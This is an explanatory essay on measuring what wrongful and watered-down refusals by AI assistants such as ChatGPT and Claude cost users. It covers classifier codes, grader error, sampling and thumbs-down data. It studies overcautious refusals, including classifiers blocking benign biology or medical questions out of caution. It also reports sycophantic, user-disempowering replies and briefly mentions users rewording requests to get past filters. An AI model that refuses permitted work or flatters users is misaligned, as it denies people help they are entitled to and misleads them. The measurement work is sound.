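# Measuring the cost of AI refusals with production data and user feedback

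## What a refusal costs, and what live use can reveal about it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude sometimes refuse requests, meaning that they decline all or part of what a person asks. They refuse requests for help with weapons, hacking or self-harm, but they also refuse some harmless requests. Developers can study refusals in production telemetry, the data that a deployed system records while people use it, to try to work out what the mistaken refusals cost.

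### Two routes to a refusal

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a safety classifier. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, which it does in ordinary text, worded a little differently each time. A safety classifier is a separate automated model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes such a block as a normal reply with a code marking it as a refusal and, usually, a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". The block can come before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. If it comes partway through, the programmer should discard the partial answer.

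A developer can count coded refusals with a database query, but a person or another model has to read the conversations to count the refusals that a model wrote.

Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the requests that its classifiers flagged went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. This is better for the user than a refusal, though the user still loses some capability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. The five-point gap is only a rough guide to the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

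### Rightful, wrongful and partial refusals

A refusal is wrongful if the developer's own policy would allow the request, and rightful if the policy forbids it. An innocent person can still get a rightful refusal, because the system cannot see who is typing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining the same message arriving from 1,000 different users and choosing the reply that works best for all of them. It argues that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help, which means the other 999,999 also get a rightful refusal.

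This definition leaves out the loss when a policy deliberately blocks harmless requests. In its account of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as uses that the classifier is not meant to block, and adds that its classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution. A vaccine researcher blocked out of caution loses as much as one blocked by mistake, but only the mistake counts as wrongful. Policies can also protect things other than safety. One of Anthropic's refusal categories covers help with building competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Any figure for wrongful refusals takes the policy as given, so a developer could lower the figure by making the policy stricter, without answering any more requests.

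Many refusals are partial, meaning that the model answers but withholds or waters down some of what the user asked for, or buries it under warnings. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5.2 Instant, in which a user wanted trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The reply opened with a yes, then ruled out any help with hitting a real target and offered textbook formulas, examples with fictional numbers and a "safe version" of the task. OpenAI presented this as a fault. The newer model just asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance.

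Partial refusals can also be rightful. In an example from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a user asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user could be a display technician or someone building a bomb. GPT-5 withheld the numbers and offered a checklist of specifications to request from the manufacturer, plus a circuit template with no values filled in. The company intended this result, although it leaves a licensed technician without the numbers. OpenAI's older training pushed models either to comply fully or to refuse. The newer method penalises unsafe content in the answer and otherwise rewards helpfulness, which encourages the model to give whatever part it safely can.

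As more developers train models this way, partial refusals will probably account for more of the cost, and they are harder to find than outright ones. Askell and Carlsmith object in particular to watered-down answers given without explanation. A user who does not know that an answer was watered down has no reason to complain about it.

### Frequency times loss

Refusal cost is what users and others lose through wrongful refusals: how often they happen, times how much each one matters. Requests differ a great deal, so it makes sense to do the sum separately for each kind and then add up:

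refusal cost = (n₁ × l₁) + (n₂ × l₂) + …

Here n is the number of wrongful refusals of one kind of request over some period, and l is the average loss from each.

Suppose that in one week an assistant wrongly refuses 10,000 requests for rude limericks, and each refusal wastes about a minute while the user rewords the request or gives up. Those users lose roughly 167 hours in total. In the same week, the assistant wrongly refuses 20 people who have accidentally taken too much of a common painkiller and want to know whether the dose is dangerous. Nineteen of them call a poison line and lose a few minutes. The twentieth waits until morning, gets treatment late and spends 17 extra days in hospital, or about 400 hours. The medical refusals make up 0.2% of the wrongful refusals but account for about 70% of the time lost.

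A team that tracked only the number of refusals would work on the limericks first, because halving those refusals would halve the total. That would save 83 hours, while fixing the refusals of medical questions would save 400 hours but barely change the total.

Hours are a crude measure of loss, and the result depends entirely on the one bad outcome in 20. If the twentieth person had also called the poison line, the limericks would have accounted for the larger loss. Telemetry can provide a rough estimate of n but seldom of l, because the worst of the loss happens after the user has closed the window.

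### Who bears the cost

Askell and Carlsmith list the direct costs of an unhelpful answer: users don't get information, people looking for important resources don't get support, and legitimate business tasks don't get done. In some settings, the refusal itself can also do harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals perceive refusals in conversations about mental health, warns of designs that worsen a person's distress or make it harder for them to get care.

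A refusal can also harm the people the user would have helped. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a nurse who asks about medications and potential overdoses. If Claude declines, the nurse loses some time. The patient may be harmed more, but doesn't appear in the logs.

Businesses that build products on a model can pay for its refusals. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output in three of its five refusal categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It says these are the categories where it measures few false positives. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short chunk of text), a refused 100,000-token biology document costs the customer a dollar, which is usually far less than the cost of the unfinished work.

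Refusals lose the developer business. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured a related effect, whether a refusal makes the user less likely to send another message. Language models' outputs are partly random, so the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. Kireyev used this randomness to compare near-identical prompts in two public collections of chat logs. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of logs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 2.9 percentage points (in one sample of GPT-4o conversations) and 17.4 (for the original GPT-4 of March 2023). In the other six, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero.

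Two of these results show how easily continuation rates can be misread. With Koala-13b, an older open model, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The gap fell to about 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, since people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. In one set of GPT-3.5 logs, people seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, but 78% of their non-empty follow-ups retried or escalated the refused request.

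I would not carry these magnitudes over to a commercial product today.

The logs come from research platforms whose users are disproportionately enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models are old. Kireyev tracked the next message in a conversation, not cancelled subscriptions. An automated moderation filter had scored the prompts as at least slightly risky, so many of the refusals may well have been justified.

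### Why developers look at live use

Developers already have a cheaper tool in offline evaluation, which tests a model on a fixed set of prompts without live users. These tests are repeatable and can run before launch, and developers know in advance which prompts deserve an answer. But a fixed set contains only the cases that someone thought of. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic expected the update to unblock questions about interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms, among others. Someone writing test prompts for a bioweapons filter might not think to include a question about a cholesterol reading. OpenAI likewise learned from user feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant was refusing questions it could have answered safely, and said that problems of tone and conversational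 flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

Offline tests are also a poor measure of how often wrongful refusals happen in live use. Suppose a test has 100 prompts about biology homework and 100 about fiction, and the model wrongly refuses ten of the first group and none of the second. The test gives a wrongful refusal rate of 5%. If biology homework makes up 1% of live requests and fiction the other 99%, the live rate is 0.1%. Many test sets are also deliberately harder than ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company picks examples likely to draw bad responses, and that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic. The company still runs these tests because such conversations are so rare in live use that small changes in method can shift estimates from live traffic a lot.

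Live use offers five main sources of evidence. Refusal counts measure how often the system declines, using classifier codes or a reading of the replies. User feedback includes thumbs-down ratings, written reports and behavior such as retrying. Clustered usage analysis groups conversations by topic, and tools such as Anthropic's Clio do this without showing analysts the individual conversations. In a classifier audit, reviewers check a sample of a safety classifier's verdicts for mistakes. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares outcomes.

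| Source | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal counts | Is the system declining more often than last month? | How many of those refusals were wrongful? |
| User feedback | Which refusals bother people enough to react? | How many people met the same refusal and left in silence? |
| Clustered usage analysis | On which topics do refusals pile up? | What did each refusal cost the person who met it? |
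| Classifier audits | What share of the flagged requests were harmless? | How often does the model itself wrongly refuse? |
| A/B tests | Does a change in refusals alter what users do next? | Are those users better off? |

OpenAI misjudged the last question in the table in 2025, when it launched a flattering version of ChatGPT that had done well with users in testing. A/B tests of refusals are also hard to run. Kireyev points out that to measure the cost of refusals, a developer would have to answer some of the risky prompts that its policy says to refuse. A company that only rents the model cannot adjust its refusals at all.

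### The same 1,000 blocks in three units

Published refusal rates are hard to compare because companies use different denominators. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 queries in a week, in 200,000 sessions from 40,000 users, and its classifier blocks 1,000 queries. Some people try again after a block, so the blocks fall in 600 sessions from 400 users. The service could report a refusal rate of 0.1% of queries, 0.3% of sessions, or 1% of users.

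| Unit | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Sessions | 600 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Users | 400 | 40,000 | 1.0% |

All three percentages are correct, and the largest is ten times the smallest. The per-user figure also depends on the length of the period measured, since more people will run into at least one block over a month than over a shorter period, even if the classifier doesn't change.

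Real figures also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. Anthropic reported a rate per session, saying that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If every session carried an independent 5% risk, a person with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of at least one fallback. But the risk is surely not independent, and the average describes neither a biologist, who would meet fallbacks constantly, nor a novelist, who would hardly ever meet one.

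Fallback also complicates counting by query. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's programming interface can send its later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour. A user who sends nine more messages in that hour gets ten answers from the weaker model after a single block.

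## Counting refusals in live conversations

To estimate how often a deployed model wrongly refuses people, a developer samples conversations, finds the refusals, decides which were wrongful, and calculates a rate with a margin of error. Finding the refusals and deciding which were wrongful are the hardest steps, because both depend on how someone interprets the text.

### Refusals that leave a code

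When a safety classifier stops a request to one of Anthropic's newer models, the reply has the value "refusal" in its stop_reason field. A second field gives the policy category and a one-sentence explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording can change, so a count should rely on the category. Some blocks match no named category and have an empty category value, so a tally by category needs a row for them.

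Even these counts can miss blocks. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* points out that a block arrives as a successful response, so a dashboard that tracks only errors will not show it. If a weaker model takes over as a fallback and answers, the reply ends with the normal code for a finished answer, and the block appears only in a marker at the point of handoff. Later messages that go straight to the weaker model don't have the marker, so the developer has to check which model answered them.

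The count can also be too high. If an application leaves the blocked message in the conversation, the refusals continue on later turns, so one bad verdict can cause a dozen refusals. It therefore helps to count affected conversations as well as blocks.

The category identifies only the policy area. Anthropic notes that benign work can trigger most of the categories, so someone still has to read the request to decide whether the block was wrongful.

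### Refusals in the model's own words

The simplest way to find refusals that the model wrote is a keyword rule, which searches replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I can't help with" or "As an AI language model". Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run, but they go out of date as models change their wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models word their refusals, mainly by sending 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. A developer still searching for "sorry" would have counted almost no refusals by 2026, even if the models had refused just as often.

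A rule that searches for "I can't" or "I won't" would do better, since about 90% of the refusals in the main study explicitly rejected the request. It would still miss most of the other 10%, and if a user asked the model to write a polite note declining a wedding invitation, the rule would wrongly flag the note as a refusal.

Partial refusals are even harder to count, because many contain no refusal phrase. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer about long-distance archery, for example, opened with a yes. Models also sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree to do it and then don't. Li and colleagues therefore labelled replies by how much of the requested output they contained, regardless of what they announced: all of it (full compliance), a recognisable part (partial compliance) or none (non-compliance). On their harmful prompts, 17% of replies complied fully, 4% partially and 77% not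 at all. Safety filters blocked most of the rest. The proportions would be very different in ordinary traffic.

When there are many conversations to label, another language model, called a grader, usually applies definitions like these. The developer gives it the conversation and written instructions, and it returns a label. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the instructions they had written for human labellers plus 25 worked examples, and it matched the human verdict on 95 of 100 test replies. Grading cost Kireyev about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

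Graders' agreement rates make them look more consistent than they are. Kireyev compared GPT-5.4-mini with WildGuard, an openly available safety classifier, and found that they agreed on 89% of first replies. Roughly a tenth of the replies in Kireyev's samples were refusals. Two graders that each labeled a random tenth of the replies as refusals would agree 82% of the time, mostly on replies that neither had labeled a refusal, so 89% is a modest result.

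The graders disagreed most on GPT-4o-mini. In one sample of 7,348 risky prompts, GPT-5.4-mini labeled 978 responses as refusals (13.3%), while WildGuard labeled 339 (4.6%). Kireyev suspects that GPT-4o-mini gave many soft refusals, such as "I cannot do X, but here is Y". A grader could reasonably count such a response as either a refusal or an answer, so the developer has to specify in the instructions how to label it, preferably with a separate label for partial refusals.

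Graders also refuse to grade some conversations. In Li and colleagues' study, the grader declined to classify 0.5% of the replies because of their content. OpenAI's content filter rejected some of Kireyev's grading requests, and Kireyev used WildGuard's labels for those. Dropping such conversations would remove some of the most sensitive material from the sample, where refusals are likely to be common.

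Different methods can give very different refusal rates even on the same logs. Most published figures come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from a site where people try out and compare models, and WildChat has chats that users shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) grouped replies by the similarity of their text and looked for the groups that contained refusals. They estimated that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. Kireyev's graders found much higher rates. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna-33b refused in 6.3% of its replies and Llama-2-13b-chat in 21.8%. In ordinary WildChat traffic, GPT-4.1-mini refused in 1.9% of its replies and GPT-4o-mini in 5.7%.

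Some of this gap comes from the choice of models and conversations, and some probably comes from the method, since grouping by similarity works best on stock refusals with similar wording. Neither set of figures separates wrongful refusals from rightful ones.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When refusals are rare, a good grader can still give a badly wrong rate. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the true refusal rate is 1%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%. Out of 100,000 replies, the grader would produce these labels:

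| | Real refusals | Other replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as refusals | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Labelled as answers | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The observed refusal rate is 1.89%, almost double the true rate of 1%, and more than half of the replies labelled as refusals are ordinary answers. The grader mislabels only 1% of ordinary replies, but there are 99 times as many of them as there are refusals.

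The observed rate is the sum of the refusals caught and the false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0089 / 0.89, which is 1%.

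The correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. Suppose people check 1,000 replies that are not refusals and find that the grader labeled ten of them as refusals. The estimated specificity is 99%, but with that sample the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 98.2% to 99.5%. Putting those two values into the formula gives true refusal rates of about 0.1% and 1.5%. If specificity were 98%, the formula would return a negative rate, which would mean that the assumed value is wrong or that random error is larger than the rate being measured.

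Most published checks of graders are too small for counting refusals in live conversations. Li and colleagues used 100 replies, of which 77 were refusals and 23 were not. A grader could label all 23 correctly and still have a false alarm rate above 10%. That rate would matter little in their study, where most replies were refusals, but it would ruin an estimate from live traffic, where refusals are rare.

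A developer can avoid much of the problem by having people read the replies that the grader flagged. In the example, they would throw out the 990 false alarms and keep the 900 real refusals. Dividing 900 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives the true total of 1,000 refusals. But to measure the sensitivity, they would still have to look for missed refusals among the 98,110 replies that the grader passed, and only about one in a thousand of those is a refusal.

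Human readers make mistakes too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader for factual errors that agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. OpenAI staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the human checkers did.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on both the grader and the model whose replies it grades. If a new model refuses more softly, the same grader may miss more of its refusals, and the refusal rate will appear to fall. So the developer has to check the grader again at each launch before comparing the new rate with the old one.

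### Deciding which refusals were wrongful

Some refusals have nothing to do with policy. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals include those about privacy, sexual or violent content, legal compliance and dangerous information. "Cannot" refusals include those in which the model lacks a skill, can't produce an image, doesn't know about recent events, or hasn't received the file the user is talking about. The researchers labelled 8,650 refusals, 4,894 of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

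Taken literally, the definition of a wrongful refusal would include a true statement such as "I can't open that link", since no policy forbids opening links. It makes sense to count true statements of inability separately, because the developer would have to add a capability to prevent them. False ones belong with the wrongful refusals. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which examined WildChat conversations, found that the reasons the models gave for refusing were not always correct. A labeller therefore needs to know what the model could do on the date of the conversation, with the tools it had.

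People often can't tell which category a refusal belongs to. Von Recum and colleagues had four people independently label 501 refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27% of them. The researchers had picked an unusually varied set, so ordinary refusals should be easier to label. But many refusals give no reason, so the labeller has to guess one from the request. In Li and colleagues' study, 23% of refusals overall and 92% of GPT-4o's gave no reason.

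Von Recum and colleagues did not try to label whether each refusal was appropriate, which they considered a separate question involving ethics, law and culture. A developer measuring the cost of refusals has to answer that question, but can narrow it to whether the company's policy allowed the request. Policy staff know the rules best, but a biochemist can better judge whether a lab protocol is dangerous, so difficult areas need both policy staff and subject experts. Labellers should work independently and without seeing a model's suggested answer, which might sway them.

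Judging whether a refusal was wrongful also requires knowing which version of the policy applied to that user. A business can instruct a model to discuss only its own products, and the model is then right to refuse to write a limerick. Von Recum and colleagues found few refusals of this kind because public collections seldom include the business's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users under 18 and says the model can refuse more widely when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. GPT-6 Astra could therefore refuse the same message from two people and be wrong to refuse only one of them.

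Labellers can't tell from a message alone who sent it or why. A locksmith and a burglar can ask how to open the same lock in the same words. If labellers try to guess which one they are reading, their answers will depend on how suspicious they are. Asking what the policy requires for that message from anyone who might plausibly send it is more reliable, much as Askell and Carlsmith suggest with their 1,000 imagined users. Labellers should still read the whole conversation, because a refusal can look absurd next to the last message when the harmful intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on cases where no single message shows that intent.

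Labellers won't agree on every refusal. Suppose they examine 200 randomly chosen refusals and judge 60 wrongful and 110 rightful, but can't agree on the other 30. The wrongful share is then between 30% and 45%. If 1% of replies are refusals, between 0.30% and 0.45% of replies are wrongful refusals, before allowing for sampling error. Publishing this range is better than having a senior reviewer break the ties, because its width also shows how unclear the policy is.

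### Margins of error and rare refusals

For a simple random sample, the margin of error depends mostly on how many refusals the sample contains. With 10,000 independent conversations and a refusal rate of 1%, the usual 95% margin is about 0.2 percentage points either way. Conversations are seldom independent, though, because the same people come back and ask for similar things. In the *User Misconceptions* sample, refusals appeared in 36.0% of GPT-3.5 conversations and 27.2% of GPT-4 conversations. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for conversations from the same internet address. A developer can account for this repetition by sampling users instead of conversations, or by grouping conversations by user when calculating the margin.

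A larger random sample won't help much in finding the rare refusals that cause the most harm. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a week, of which 2,000 concern possible poisoning or overdose, and the model wrongly refuses in 5% of those, or 100 conversations. A random sample of 2,000 conversations from that week would include about four that concern poisoning or overdose, and there is an 82% chance that it would contain none of the 100 wrongful refusals. A team reading the sample would probably conclude that the problem did not exist.

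Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. With the same budget of 2,000, the team could read 1,000 emergency conversations and 1,000 others:

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Conversations read | Wrongful refusals expected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical emergencies | 0.2% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Everything else | 99.8% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |

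Fifty cases are enough to show what is going wrong. To get the overall rate, the team weights each stratum by its share of traffic, which gives 0.002 × 5% + 0.998 × 0.3%, or about 0.31%. Dividing 53 refusals by 2,000 conversations would give 2.65%, more than eight times too high. This design makes the overall rate less precise, because the team read only half of its conversations from the stratum that contains nearly all the traffic.

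Published figures from targeted samples can be misread in the same way. *User Misconceptions* found at least one explicit refusal in 138 of 450 labelled conversations, or 30.7%. The researchers had selected particular kinds of request and left out many conversations in which the model wrote the program, so the figure doesn't represent WildChat as a whole.

The gain from stratified sampling depends on choosing strata where refusals are common. Kireyev oversampled WildChat conversations whose opening message had an automated moderation score above a low threshold. For GPT-4.1-mini, 14.1% of replies in the oversample were refusals, compared with 1.9% in general traffic. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was slightly lower in the oversample, at 5.4% compared with 5.7%. Moderation scores are also a poor guide to wrongful refusals, because a harmless question that a model might refuse, such as one about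 a cholesterol reading, would score near zero. Useful strata might include medical and legal topics, conversations where the user rephrased a request, and each of the classifier's categories. The team should keep some of its budget for a random sample of all other conversations, to find problems it didn't anticipate.

### Tests built from production conversations

Developers also use live conversations in offline evaluations. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. According to the GPT-5 card, the conversations are representative of production data, cover several languages and have many turns. Graders check whether each reply is "not_unsafe", meaning it did not break OpenAI's safety policy.

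This measure can't detect wrongful refusals. A model that declined every request would score close to 100%.

The version in the GPT-6 Astra card has the same limitation. Its main measure is "safe completion", the rate at which the model's replies and actions are not disallowed. The test set is deliberately hard, like OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations, so its error rates do not describe ordinary traffic. OpenAI also ran the tests without the live product's other safeguards, so the results leave out any refusals that separate classifiers would have imposed.

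OpenAI does test for wrongful refusals separately. A chart in the same card plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both. OpenAI also says the model is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary warnings, so the testing covers some partial refusals too. But the card does not say that the legitimate requests came from production, and it does not estimate how often users are wrongly refused.

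OpenAI has published something closer to a live measurement of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It scored a random sample of GPT-5's replies from early live tests and found that they were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell by 64%. The same procedure would work for wrongful refusals if OpenAI had a grader it trusted to recognise them.

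## Reading thumbs-down data, reports and other user reactions

Users often react to a refusal, and a developer can collect their reactions without paying anyone to label conversations. Some of this feedback is explicit, meaning that the user gives it deliberately, for example by pressing a thumbs-down button. The rest is implicit, and the developer has to infer why the user reworded the request, switched to another model or left. Both kinds can reveal wrongful refusals that nobody thought to test for, but they are much less reliable for measuring how common those refusals are.

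### What users do after a refusal

Every common reaction to a refusal has at least one explanation that has nothing to do with a wrongful refusal.

| Reaction | Why it might follow a wrongful refusal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The user needed a harmless answer | The user wanted something the policy forbids |
| Reason tag | The user blames the refusal, not an error | The menu had no better option |
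| Written report | The user explains why the request was harmless | The explanation is untrue |
| Appeal against a block | The user cares enough to ask for a second look | The user is probing the filter |
| Rewording the request | The user thinks the model misunderstood | The user is disguising a harmful request |
| Regenerating the reply | The user expects a second try to work | The user hopes the filter will slip |
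| Switching model | The user expects another model to answer | The user was comparing models anyway |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user accepted the refusal |

Written reports are the most informative user reactions, because users sometimes describe what happened after the refusal. A report might mention a missed deadline or a night in hospital, whereas a thumbs-down counts the same whether the model refused to write a limerick or to answer a question about an overdose. Anthropic set up reporting channels for false positives in Fable 5. When a user appeals a block, someone also reviews it and decides whether it was wrong. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so if reviewers overturn 60 of 100 appealed blocks, that does not mean 60% of all blocks were wrong.

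Tags that record why users gave a thumbs-down can only be used to count refusals if the menu lists refusal as a reason. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a public chatbot from Meta whose users could pick a reason after a thumbs-down. Users disliked about 3% of the larger version's messages, mostly because they found them off topic (1.15%) or nonsensical (1.10%). The menu had no option for refusals, so someone whose request the chatbot declined might have chosen "Off Topic / Ignoring Me" or "Other", and nobody could count refusals from the tags. A tag such as "declined a reasonable request" would help, although users whose requests were rightly declined, such as those asking for bomb instructions, could choose it too.

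The way a user rewords a request is often more informative than the fact that they tried again. Someone who adds that the medicine is for a dog and the vet is closed is supplying context, while someone who replaces a drug's name with a code word may be trying to get past a filter. If the model refuses a request and then fully answers it when the user regenerates the reply, the refusal was a mistake if the policy allows the request, and the answer was a mistake if it doesn't. A developer can search the logs for such pairs and have reviewers decide which reply was wrong.

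Leaving is the hardest reaction to interpret. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* went to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused. In OpenAI's logs, that person would look much like someone who had stopped for an unrelated reason. A thumbs-down is also limited, because it records the user's reaction at the time and misses any later change of mind. Another participant was annoyed by a refusal but came to accept it, deciding that the model was "just a machine trying to be safe".

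Sometimes a conversation ends because of how the product or the data collection works. Kireyev dropped one OpenAI model, o1-mini, because all its conversations in WildChat stopped after the first reply, and it seems unlikely that every user chose to stop there.

A longer conversation isn't always a better one. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes an attempt to improve a chatbot using signals such as whether the user replied. Optimising for replies produced more controversial messages than optimising for any other signal the researchers tried, possibly because such messages provoke people into answering.

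### How many people rate

Few companies publish how often users rate replies. One exception is Google, whose programmers use a coding assistant called Cider Chat. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 of them over nine weeks, including only those who had made more than ten requests. They sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 replies, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%. If 1% of replies had been refusals and the programmers had rated them as often as other replies, the nine weeks of data would have contained about two rated refusals.

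Users of BlenderBot 3 rated far more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that they gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. The rating rate is higher when measured by conversation or by user, since 19% of conversations included at least one rating and 31% of users rated something. BlenderBot was a public research demonstration, and people trying it out may be more willing to rate it than people trying to finish their work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a comparable rate for its assistant.

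The BlenderBot researchers also had crowdworkers check 6,207 of the messages that users hadn't rated. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority verdict was "good" for 82.5% of the messages. If that share held for all 2.6 million unrated messages, about 460,000 of them were not good, which is more than seven for each of the roughly 60,000 thumbs-downs that users gave.

In the original BlenderBot 3 study, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Some of the disagreement may come from crowdworkers not knowing what the user wanted, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the user's rating was bad.

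People who rate responses are probably more annoyed, more delighted or more invested in the product than people who don't, so a developer can't simply scale up their ratings to represent all users. Someone who leaves for good after one refusal gives no rating, while a loyal customer may rate the same fault every week. Counting users instead of ratings corrects for the repeated ratings but not for the missing ones.

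### Rightful refusals also earn thumbs-downs

People dislike refusals even when refusing is right. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants judged how models responded to various requests. The type of response, such as full compliance or a particular style of refusal, explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%. Ratings therefore seem to depend mostly on whether and how the model refused.

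In an experiment with 599 people, participants were on average most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*). Each participant saw 18 responses to general-knowledge questions, with either no refusals, a few or many. Participants noticed that the made-up answers were less accurate. The refusals concerned a lack of knowledge, not a safety policy, so the result may not carry over exactly to safety refusals. But it suggests that users can prefer a reply to a refusal even when they are partly aware that the reply is less accurate.

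Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals in the same experiment, but only when refusals were infrequent. A developer could therefore reduce thumbs-downs by adding a polite reason to each refusal, while wrongly refusing as many people as before.

Only users can give a thumbs-down, so the ratings leave out third parties affected by a refusal. Suppose a man asks for help tracking his former partner's phone, the assistant refuses, and he gives the reply a thumbs-down. The log records one unhappy user but not the benefit to the former partner, who doesn't know the refusal happened.

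Complaints about refusals can rise while wrongful refusals fall. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses 4,000 requests in March and rightly refuses 6,000. Users press thumbs-down on 2% of the wrongful refusals and 1% of the rightful ones. In April, the developer releases a better model, and wrongful refusals fall to 3,000. But a trick for getting past the safeguards spreads on social media, and the people who try it push rightful refusals up to 8,000. The developer also moves the thumbs-down button to a more visible place, which doubles both rates. As a result, the number of thumbs-downs on refusals rises from 140 to 280.

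| | March refusals | Rated down | March thumbs-downs | April refusals | Rated down | April thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 3,000 | 4% | 120 |
| Rightful | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.4% | 140 | 11,000 | 2.5% | 280 |

Thumbs-downs on refusals doubled, even though the assistant wrongly refused 1,000 fewer requests. Someone looking only at the ratings would probably conclude the new model was worse and might withdraw it.

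The team could partly correct for the button by checking whether thumbs-downs on ordinary answers had also doubled. If they had, halving the April figure would bring it back to 140, the same as in March. The corrected figure still wouldn't show the improvement, because the extra complaints about rightful refusals exactly offset it. The team can separate the two effects only by reading the refusals.

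### When users like what harms them

Thumbs-ups have a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might "disempower" users by leaving them with false beliefs, making their moral judgments for them, or leading them to act against their own values. Examples include confirming a user's theory that the neighbours are spying on them and writing every message in a romance for the user to send.

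The researchers, two of the four at Anthropic, sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A Claude model graded each one for how much potential it had to disempower the user. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average, and this held for all three kinds of harm. (The study's better-known sample of 1.5 million conversations, from one week in December 2025, measured how common such conversations are. It played no part in the comparison of ratings.)

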